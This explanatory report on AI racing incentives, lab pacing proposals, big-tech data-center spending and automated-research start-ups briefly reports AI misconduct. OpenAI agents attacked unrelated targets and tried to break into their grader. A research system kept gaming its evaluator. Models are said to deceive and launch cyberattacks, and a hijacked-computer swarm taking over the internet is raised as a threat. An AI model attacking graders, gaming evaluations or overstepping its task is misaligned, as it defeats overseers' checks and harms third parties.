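Anthropic wrote in June that slowing AI development would probably be good if it gave people more time to deal with the consequences. It also wrote that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change which lab is in front. How much a lab loses by falling behind depends on whether a lead compounds.

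Suppose two equally capable labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can slow down or race. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it pulls ahead, its lead compounds, and it ends up with 90 while the other gets 10. Racing also raises the risk of a disaster that would cost each lab 100. The risk is 5 percent if both slow down, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both race. Subtracting the expected cost of a disaster from each lab's share gives these payoffs (all the numbers are invented):

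| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A: 45, B: 45 | A: −10, B: 70 |
| **Lab A races** | A: 70, B: −10 | A: 20, B: 20 |

If B slows down, A gets 70 by racing and 45 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and loses 10 by slowing down. So A should race whatever B does, and B should do the same. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each ends up with 20 although each would get 45 if both slowed down.

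Suppose instead that a lead does not compound, and a lab that races alone gets only 55 of the prize while the other gets 45. With the same risks as before, racing alone is worth 35, less than the 45 each lab gets if both slow down. A lab whose rival races gets 25 by slowing down and 20 by racing too. Both labs should therefore slow down even without a treaty or law. In a narrow range between the two cases, where a lab racing alone gets 60 to 65 of the prize, each lab does best by copying the other.

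The labs' choices depend on what they believe about the lead. If they expect it to compound and it does not, they take on more risk for a lasting advantage that neither can gain. They could easily make this mistake, because the estimates of λ/β for AI research have wide intervals and rivals can copy much of what a leading lab develops.

With verification, a lab can slow down on the condition that its rival does too. Suppose both agree to slow down, and each resumes racing if it catches the other cheating. A lab that cheats undetected gets 70, and one that is caught early gets 20. If the chance of early detection is q, cheating yields 70 − 50q on average, which is less than the 45 from keeping the agreement once q is above one half. The agreement could therefore hold even if inspectors miss many violations. But they have to detect cheating early, because a lab whose lead has already compounded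 keeps most of its gain.

Even so, that standard may be hard to meet. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many ordinary uses. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have built verification systems for other dangerous technologies, but the infrastructure and trust behind them took decades to develop.

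A law could instead penalize any lab that races. If the penalty were greater than 30, slowing down would be each lab's best choice whatever the other did. But if the law does not reach Lab B's country, only Lab A faces the penalty, so A slows down alone and gets −10.

A large enough reward for slowing down would have the same effect as the penalty. Amodei thinks something like this reward already exists. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This "Race to the Top" could spread practices that require little sacrifice, but to bring about a slowdown in the example, the reward would have to be worth nearly a third of the whole prize.

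Labs sometimes slow down alone. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic saw no need to, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI's revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and some of its investors wanted it to catch up. But its agents had just attacked another company. The payoff table leaves out harms that fall mainly on the lab responsible, such as damage to its reputation, and these give a lab a reason to slow down even when its rival won't.

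### What the companies propose

Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was OpenAI's accident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

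Amodei rejects halting training. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for dangerous behavior. Today's models can deceive and launch cyberattacks, so researchers could use the extra time to work out why.

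The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this into principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. Government could block commercial release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The most novel idea is a waiting period during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait is meant to separate AI that helps with routine engineering, which he regards as harmless, from AI that builds its successors without human intervention or understanding, which he regards as dangerous.

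Anthropic will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. The shares would more likely have fallen if the delay seriously threatened the company's position, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

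OpenAI would limit the models' abilities instead. In October, Altman had shown employees three proposals for pacing that the industry was discussing. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* (2026) stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier lab to agree. On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the plan would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lab can measure this during pretraining, so it could stop before training the model to act as an agent.

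Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but he also raised serious objections. He thinks perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable, such as the reasoning skills that distinguish o3 from GPT-4o. He also thinks the measure is easy to game. For instance, a lab could leave some kinds of text out of pretraining, so that the model predicted them badly and stayed within the limit, and then teach it that material later.

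His other objection is that a perplexity limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, because the gains from it barely affect perplexity. That could make models less safe as well as harder to measure, since rewarding high scores may encourage models to attack their graders, as OpenAI's agents tried to do. Combining perplexity with tests of finished models could avoid some of these problems, but the limit would be much less simple.

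President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check again, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

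Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how soon. The outside auditors could in principle provide the detection that the payoff example requires, but the companies have not agreed on a speed for them to check. Trump called the accord morally binding, but there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

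### How much these steps would slow AI

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put Anthropic's measures and Amodei's proposed law into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the results:

| Step | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
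| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay has the smallest effect because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect, but even a one-week effect would be only a sixth of the delay. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since the delay can set a company back by weeks in the race to sell its next model while slowing the technology as a whole by only days.

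A waiting period works differently because it applies to each new model. Suppose a lab's current model makes its research 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a new model would make it 1.5 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, the lab keeps using the current model and does the equivalent of 18.2 days of unaided research instead of 21. With the new model, it would then need just under two days to make up the difference. Twelve such waits would delay the lab by about three weeks in total. But if the new model made research three times as fast, a single wait would delay the lab by about eight days. The rule therefore slows a lab most when a new model is much more capable than the last, which is also when its safety staff have the most to check.

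Its weak point is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities". A lab could introduce improvements in small steps and argue that none was significant. Lifland's estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. The estimates are also medians of very wide distributions, from a model that depends on an assumption about how quickly automated research will accelerate.

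OpenAI's restriction of work on Astra-class models in August shows another way a limit can lose force. Most of the freed chips went to other models, and the percentages in OpenAI's September report imply that the Astra class had been using only about a quarter of the reinforcement learning chips. Holding back one dangerous model made sense as a safety measure, but most of OpenAI's research capacity was still in use.

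OpenAI took other steps that may have slowed its work more. 刘 (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the two-week pause and that Altman expected later releases to slip. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much compute as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that would reduce the monitored work by about a sixth while the monitoring continues.

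Outsiders have trouble telling whether a pause is real. Some Chinese readers suspected that labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. One commenter on a LessWrong forum post by StanislavKrym asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its compute to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could give a better answer if they can see how the company uses its chips and publish what they find. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

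### Stopping, slowing down and staying ahead of China

Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they fall far short. He believes the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he thinks the US should resume as slowly as it could without losing. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years of slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

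Lifland would also rather limit labs' AI research compute than block models that cross a capability threshold. Kaplan's figures give this idea some support. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, so capping training runs at that size would not have affected them. But Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A cap on a lab's total research compute would also close the gap that OpenAI's restrictions left, because the lab could not get around it by moving chips from one model to another.

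Amodei responds to calls for a full stop by arguing that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He says it would delay medical and economic benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In June the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The two statements are compatible, but they make Anthropic's decision depend on an agreement that does not exist.

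Other critics fear that any slowdown would help China, and Trump has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules. Amodei shares the worry about China but thinks the US has some room to slow down. He estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay by every US lab would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese labs continued at full speed. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but a unilateral US slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead.

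The AI Futures Project's main plan puts an international agreement first, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. Amodei wants the US to seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls, which could slow Chinese labs and extend the US lead. He has welcomed a White House agreement with Beijing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A few days after the agreement, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

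## Data-center spending by the large technology companies

The companies spending the most on AI still earn most of their money in other ways. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta expect their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) to reach $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is more than OpenAI plans to spend on compute by 2030. The four companies justify the spending mainly by citing demand for cloud computing and improvements to their existing products, and much of it could pay off even if AI never invented anything.

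### How much the four companies spend

Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

| Company | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October | Spending, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
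| Microsoft | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn | about $45bn (remainder of the total) |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |

The companies have so far given no figures in their guidance for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely, unless the industry adopts a serious version of the slowdowns that Amodei and Altman have proposed.

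Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion in July, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the cost of memory chips as the main reason (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites. But capital expenditure leaves out some of what the companies have promised to pay. Meta is funding only a fifth of two data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them starting in 2028 and 2029.

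The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, provides a rough check on these totals. On November 17 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which about 93 percent, or $108 billion, came from data centers. Alphabet puts about 65 percent of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment. If the other three companies spend the same share, the four bought about $137 billion of such equipment in the third quarter. The two figures are similar, though they don't cover the same purchases, because Nvidia also sells to smaller cloud companies and governments, and Alphabet and Amazon design some of their own chips. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 percent of its revenue, and it keeps that profit even if its customers' models never make a discovery.

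Some of these companies now spend more cash than their operations bring in. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter equaled 121 percent of its operating cash flow. The company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the same quarter. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over the year to September. The company says the rise in its spending primarily reflects AI, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

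Alphabet would also find it hard to change its spending plans quickly. Its commitments to future purchases, leases and other obligations total $1.08 trillion and run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is about two years of revenue at the current rate.

### What executives tell investors

Growth in cloud sales is the strongest evidence of present demand. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, rose 39.3 percent in the third quarter to an annual rate of $184 billion. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent to $30.7 billion, and its operating income roughly tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48 percent to $33.2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення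 основного бізнесу* (2026).

Jassy bases his case to investors on this demand. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, quotes him as saying that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as soon as it is ready. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion in orders, about three years of sales at the current rate. Fortune 500 companies are spending nearly seven times as much as they did a year ago on Bedrock, AWS's service offering models from several developers.

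Jassy also expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two to three years, with most companies using several. If he is right, no lab will have pulled far ahead by then, and the strategic part of the invention claim will have been wrong for that period. Amazon profits from renting out many models, which gives it a commercial reason to make this prediction but also means its investment doesn't depend on picking the winning lab.

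Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made a similar case in July, pointing to growth of 17 percent in Search revenue, 13 percent in YouTube advertising and 82 percent in cloud revenue (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Fitzgerald counted no mentions of "superintelligence" by Amazon or Alphabet in the October round of earnings. This is a crude test, because an executive can expect AI to make discoveries without using that word.

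Alphabet's allocation of chips suggests larger ambitions. The company gives first priority to developing frontier artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work), ahead of Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to a summary of the July call in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The summary doesn't give the share of chips, so first priority could still mean a small part of the total. Alphabet might also earn most of its money from a general system through office work.

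Meta (2026) uses the word "superintelligence", which the other two do not use. Its third-quarter release describes the company's aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone" and presents the launch of its Muse models as progress toward it. Meta's costs rose 68 percent while its revenue rose 26 percent, so operating income fell by 37 percent. Management told investors that Muse is very expensive to run but should become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and profitable once its revenue reaches scale. Meta is therefore more open than Amazon about counting on a future market, but the market it describes is for personal AI assistants.

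The companies don't break down their spending by purpose, so none of this establishes how much of the roughly $730 billion depends on the invention claim. Some of it does indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from these companies and pay for part of it with money from investors who expect automated research to succeed. A cloud company can add a lab's signed contract to the same backlog as a bank's order, even though the bank can pay from its present business and the lab may need several more years of rapid growth to pay.

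OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how large this indirect share could be. Together they took in a little over $18 billion in the second quarter. If they had spent all of it on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, it would have equaled about a sixth of the three clouds' third-quarter revenue of $110 billion. Any further payments had to come from investors or lenders. The labs' share of the backlog could be much larger than their share of sales, because they sign contracts for compute they will need years later.

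### What a year of spending has to earn

A company can report healthy profits long after its spending has outpaced its sales, because it spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use the chip. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation. It expects servers and networking equipment to last six years and data centers 7 to 40 years. If it kept spending at this rate for six years, and its data centers lasted 20 years on average, depreciation would rise to about $39 billion a quarter. If revenue didn't grow, that would reduce quarterly operating income from $40.6 billion to about $10 billion.

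A similar calculation gives the revenue that the four companies need from their 2026 spending. Take $730 billion, the middle of their combined guidance, and use Alphabet's split, with 65 percent going to equipment that lasts six years and 35 percent to buildings that last 20. Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year. The level yearly payment that repays a sum K over n years at a rate of return r is

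$$P = K\,\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

For the equipment, K is $475 billion and the payment is $109 billion a year. For the buildings, K is $256 billion and the payment is $30 billion a year. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40 cents of every dollar of revenue, the 2026 spending has to bring in (109 + 30)/0.6, or about $232 billion a year.

The companies do not report AI revenue on a common basis, so cloud revenue growth is used here as a proxy. In the third quarter AWS, Google Cloud and Azure together earned about $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $157 billion more at an annual rate. That figure includes some growth unrelated to AI, but omits what AI adds to advertising, Meta's main source of revenue. On the assumptions above, another year of growth at that pace would repay about $500 billion of capital expenditure. Repaying the remaining $230 billion, just under a third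 of the 2026 total, would require faster growth.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips keep earning money:

| Chips earn for | Yearly return | New revenue needed each year | Spending that last year's cloud growth would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0% | $153bn | All of it |
| 6 years | 10% | $232bn | $500bn |
| 4 years | 10% | $300bn | $380bn |
| 3 years | 10% | $368bn | $310bn |

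A chip may still work after four years but earn much less if newer ones do the same job with less electricity. Rapid progress in chip design, expected under the invention claim, would shorten the time today's chips have to earn back their cost. The calculation is too favorable in treating all of the new equipment as an addition, since some of it has to replace older machines, and too unfavorable in including Amazon's warehouses and satellites.

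Amazon's projections roughly pass this test. The $220 billion it plans to spend in 2026 would need about $70 billion a year in new revenue, and Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in 2027, which would add about $74 billion. If he is right, the 2026 spending can pay off without a scientific breakthrough. But growth could fall short of his forecast, and Amazon plans to spend more in 2027, which would need a further increase in revenue.

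The same is true of all four companies. Spending $1 trillion in 2027 would require a further $317 billion a year. Even if spending stayed at $730 billion, after six years the companies would need about $1.4 trillion a year from the assets they had built, more than three times what the three clouds earn today. This part of the build-out needs a much larger market, which ordinary work could supply as well as research could.

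### Ordinary work or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most of the value lies in ordinary work. One of their reasons is that research explains less of economic growth than people tend to assume. Workers also become more productive when they have more and better equipment, and companies learn a great deal from making things. They also argued that research jobs require many different skills, so AI that could take over all of them could also do much of the work in the rest of the economy, and companies would probably have begun using it there first.

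US employers pay more than $15 trillion a year in wages and benefits, while the country spends about $1 trillion on research and development. Repaying the 2026 data-center spending would take $232 billion a year, which is about 1.5 percent of what employers pay workers but nearly a quarter of research and development spending. A company that sold AI only to researchers would have to capture a very large share of their budgets, and it would need a similar amount again for the next year's data centers.

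The strongest reply is that a country's spending on research is a poor measure of the research's value. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* uses a thought experiment in which a country stops all research for a year. Suppose research costs 3 percent of national income and raises productivity by 1 percent a year. The country saves the 3 percent once, but its income is 1 percent lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss has a present value of 20 percent of a year's income (1 percent divided by 0.05), nearly seven times the saving.

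This reply depends on how much growth comes from research, which Erdil and Barnett dispute. If research causes only a quarter of that growth, the loss is less than twice the saving. The return is also an average over all research, and extra projects might be worth less. Even if the return is seven to one, most of the benefit would go to people other than the inventor. Research could then be the most valuable use of AI for society while ordinary work pays for the data centers.

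AI research might also be an exception to the order of events that Erdil and Barnett expect, because it needs no physical laboratory. If AI research were automated first and this led to better models, ordinary work would be automated sooner, and part of the value of that automation would come from having automated research.

The recent progress of OpenAI's research agents gives this objection some support, because it came long before AI could do most jobs. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to accelerate by itself. Sales so far fit Erdil and Barnett's view better. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft report revenue from businesses renting computers and models for all sorts of work, but no comparable income from inventions.

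Shareholders still seem to care a great deal about the older businesses. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value after reporting that growth in Google's Search revenue had slowed to 12 percent in the third quarter, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Shareholders may also have been worried about its negative cash flow. A company that pays for its data centers partly with advertising revenue has less time to wait for a future market if advertising weakens.

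### What the build-out adds to GDP

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers has so far raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3 percent. His estimate rises to about 0.6 percent when it includes the accompanying stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend.

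These effects are small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in US history, mainly because most of the money is spent on imports, and GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $70 million on chips and equipment made abroad, investment rises by $100 million. Statisticians then subtract the $70 million of imports, so the project directly adds $30 million to GDP. The true gain is smaller if the builders and electricians who earn that $30 million would otherwise have worked on something else.

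Construction adds to GDP in the year it happens, before anyone has used the building. A data center that later stands empty adds as much during construction as one whose agents later design a successful drug. The spending shows that executives expect customers. Evidence that AI was making the economy more inventive would require output to rise faster than the labor and capital used to produce it. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI so far "debatable and not large."

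## Discovery Loop and other start-ups that sell automated research

Alphabet can pay for data centers out of its advertising revenue, but a start-up that only automates research has no such income, so its share price depends much more directly on the invention claim. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found one such start-up, Discovery Loop, with three other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. On December 2, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, the first sale of shares to outside investors.

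The round comes to about $28 million for each of the company's 43 employees, though much of the money will probably go to compute. At the $47 billion per gigawatt implied by Altman's figures for OpenAI, the whole round would pay for about 26 megawatts of data-center capacity, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI has planned.

The main investors decided to invest before the company had any results. In August, a newsletter by Jacobs and Dean from the investment firm Radical Ventures already listed all six firms that Dean named in December, including Alphabet. Dean had been seriously considering the idea for only about five weeks, according to 鲍 in *谷歌“第30号员工”Jeff Dean携三位科学家集体出走，Gurley开出药方*. The firms therefore had little to judge except the founders' plan and record. According to The AI Corner, one slide in the pitch deck lists teams that Dean had led at Google, the largest with about 4,400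 people.

Investors have paid similar sums for famous researchers with other plans. AMI Labs, which the AI pioneer Yann LeCun founded to build models of how the physical world behaves, raised a $1.03 billion seed round in March (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). Some of Discovery Loop's price may therefore reflect demand for star researchers, whatever they work on.

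### How the loop works

Discovery Loop wants AI to propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again. In machine learning, an agent might propose a change to how a model learns and write the code for it. It would then train one small model with the change and one without, compare their errors on unseen text, and use the result to choose the next change.

Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop* describes AI that would run thousands of experiments in parallel, whereas people run them one after another. Running experiments in parallel helps a great deal when they are independent, such as trying a thousand settings of the same program, but much less when each experiment builds on the last. A chain of ten one-day experiments takes ten days, however many machines are available.

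Discovery Loop is starting with machine learning, where it can be its own first customer. It chose its other early fields, chip design, materials and medicines, because ideas in them can be tested digitally, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). But digital tests are much less conclusive in some of these fields than in others. Training a model tests a machine-learning idea directly, whereas a drug that looks promising in simulation still needs years of human trials.

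Dean hopes eventually to apply the approach to nearly all of the 14 Grand Challenges, a list of engineering goals from the US National Academy of Engineering. He expects it to help with "important subproblems" rather than solve the challenges outright.

### What 5,000 loops measure

By December, Discovery Loop had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", or about 42 a day since the launch, which is one a day for each current employee. The agents worked on the company's own models and infrastructure, and on subproblems for future projects. Dean gives no figures for how many loops produced a change worth keeping or how much those changes helped.

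In a smaller example, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, left a research agent called autoresearch to improve an AI model overnight. It ran 37 experiments and delivered a 19 percent performance gain, Fortune (2026) reported in March. The gain presumably mattered more to Lütke than the number of experiments.

Running more experiments also produces more false successes. Suppose that 1 percent of 5,000 proposed changes really help, that a test detects 80 percent of those, and that 5 percent of the useless changes look good by luck. The company would find 40 real improvements and about 248 false ones, so only 14 percent of its apparent successes would be real. If it retested all the apparent successes, about 32 real improvements and 12 false ones would pass, raising the real share to 72 percent. Retesting a small AI model is cheap, but retesting a new material can mean making it again.

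Dean also says the company is at least ten times as productive per person as what its staff have seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he does not name. Anthropic's researchers, by comparison, estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. The tenfold figure may be right on some measures, but it compares whole organizations, and an experienced team with plenty of compute and no old products to maintain would probably do well per person even without agents.

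### Other companies with the same idea

Other start-ups differ mainly in what they want to discover and how they can tell whether they have succeeded.

| Company | Money | Field | How to check a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | $1.2bn raised (December 2026) | Machine learning first, then other science and engineering | Train a model and measure it; physical tests later |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Hundreds of millions of dollars sought (January 2026) | Self-improving AI and automated discovery | Automated scoring where possible |
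| CuspAI | $400m reportedly sought (June 2026) | Materials | Make the material and measure it |
| Orbital Industries | $50m raised (June 2026) | Materials | Make the material and measure it |

Recursive Superintelligence comes closest to selling a general-purpose inventing system. Its founder, Richard Socher, was seeking a valuation of around $4 billion in January, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). In June he presented the first outputs of what he calls an early version of the "Eureka Machine", a single program that could take a hard problem and produce inventions. According to Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), the company reported that the system kept trying to game its own evaluator, so strengthening the evaluator became part of the loop. A faster system can also find such loopholes faster, so the company needs better checks as well as more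 experiments.

The two materials companies, CuspAI and Orbital Industries, have a slower way to check their results. Deutscher's *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round* (2026) and Tech Times' *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials* (2026) report their funding. Discovery Loop's first round was 24 times the size of Orbital's Series B, even though a Series B is normally a later stage of funding. The difference is consistent with investors believing that automating AI research will eventually pay off in every field, but also with them paying for Dean's reputation and a larger compute bill.

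Some founders think AI should move into the physical laboratory next. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and co-founded the start-up Periodic Labs, makes that case in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). A company that does this gets results that a simulation can't supply, but it has to pay for instruments and wait for them.

### What the investors might earn

An investor can accept a high chance of failure if success would pay enough. The expected value today of a stake in a research start-up is roughly

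$$E = \frac{p\,a\,V\,s}{(1+r)^T}$$

where p is the chance of success, a is appropriability (the share the company keeps), V is the total value of the inventions, s is the investor's share of the company, r is the yearly return the investor requires, and T is the number of years until the payoff.

Discovery Loop has not disclosed its valuation. Stanciuc cites an August report of talks at about $10 billion, at which $1.2 billion would buy 12 percent. Suppose that later share sales halve this stake to 6 percent, that success takes eight years and creates inventions worth $1 trillion, and that investors require 10 percent a year. These assumptions are invented, apart from the reported valuation, and they give the following values for the stake:

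| Chance of success | Company keeps 5% of the value | Company keeps 20% | Company keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.07bn | $0.28bn | $0.70bn |
| 20% | $0.28bn | $1.12bn | $2.80bn |
| 50% | $0.70bn | $2.80bn | $7.00bn |

In the middle case, the stake is worth slightly less than the $1.2 billion that investors paid. Doubling either the chance of success or the share of the value that the company keeps would make it a very good investment. To break even, the product of the two must be at least 4.3 percent. If the company keeps only 5 percent of the value, the chance of success must be at least 86 percent, so the stake could be worth less than investors paid even if the machine will probably work.

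The table is too pessimistic because it treats failure as a total loss. A failed company may still have cash and a team that a larger firm wants to hire. If investors recovered half of their money after three years whenever the company failed, the middle case would rise from $1.12 billion to $1.48 billion, enough to justify the investment. This may be part of what GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* means when it describes the best start-ups as "human capital companies". GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, is one of Recursive's backers.

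Investors can also sell before anyone knows whether the technology works. In September, 界面's *AI初创公司Discovery Loop据报寻求融资，估值目标500亿美元* (2026) reported that Discovery Loop was seeking another round at a valuation of about $50 billion, though the terms could change. At that valuation, a 12 percent stake would be worth $6 billion on paper, five times its cost, before the company had sold anything. A high valuation may therefore reflect both what investors expect AI to invent and what they expect other investors to pay for their shares.

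### Software, licenses or products

Discovery Loop has started showing early results to a small group of companies but has not yet defined its commercial plans, according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). It could sell its software, license its discoveries or make products from them. This choice largely determines how much of the value of its discoveries it captures.

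Suppose a start-up's system finds a battery material that has a one-in-four chance of working at factory scale and would earn $1 billion if it did. Finding out whether it works would cost $150 million. A battery maker might pay $20 million for the software that found the material, whether or not the material works. A license for 10 percent of the earnings would bring the start-up $100 million if the material works, or $25 million on average. If the start-up developed the material itself, it would earn $250 million on average and spend $150 million, for an expected profit of $100 million.

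Making the product is worth four or five times as much in this example, but the start-up loses $150 million three times out of four. Eight attempts would use up the seed round, with a 10 percent chance that all eight would fail. A company with enough money for many attempts can take that risk more easily. Others may prefer to sell software for a small but reliable share of the value, as toolmakers usually do.

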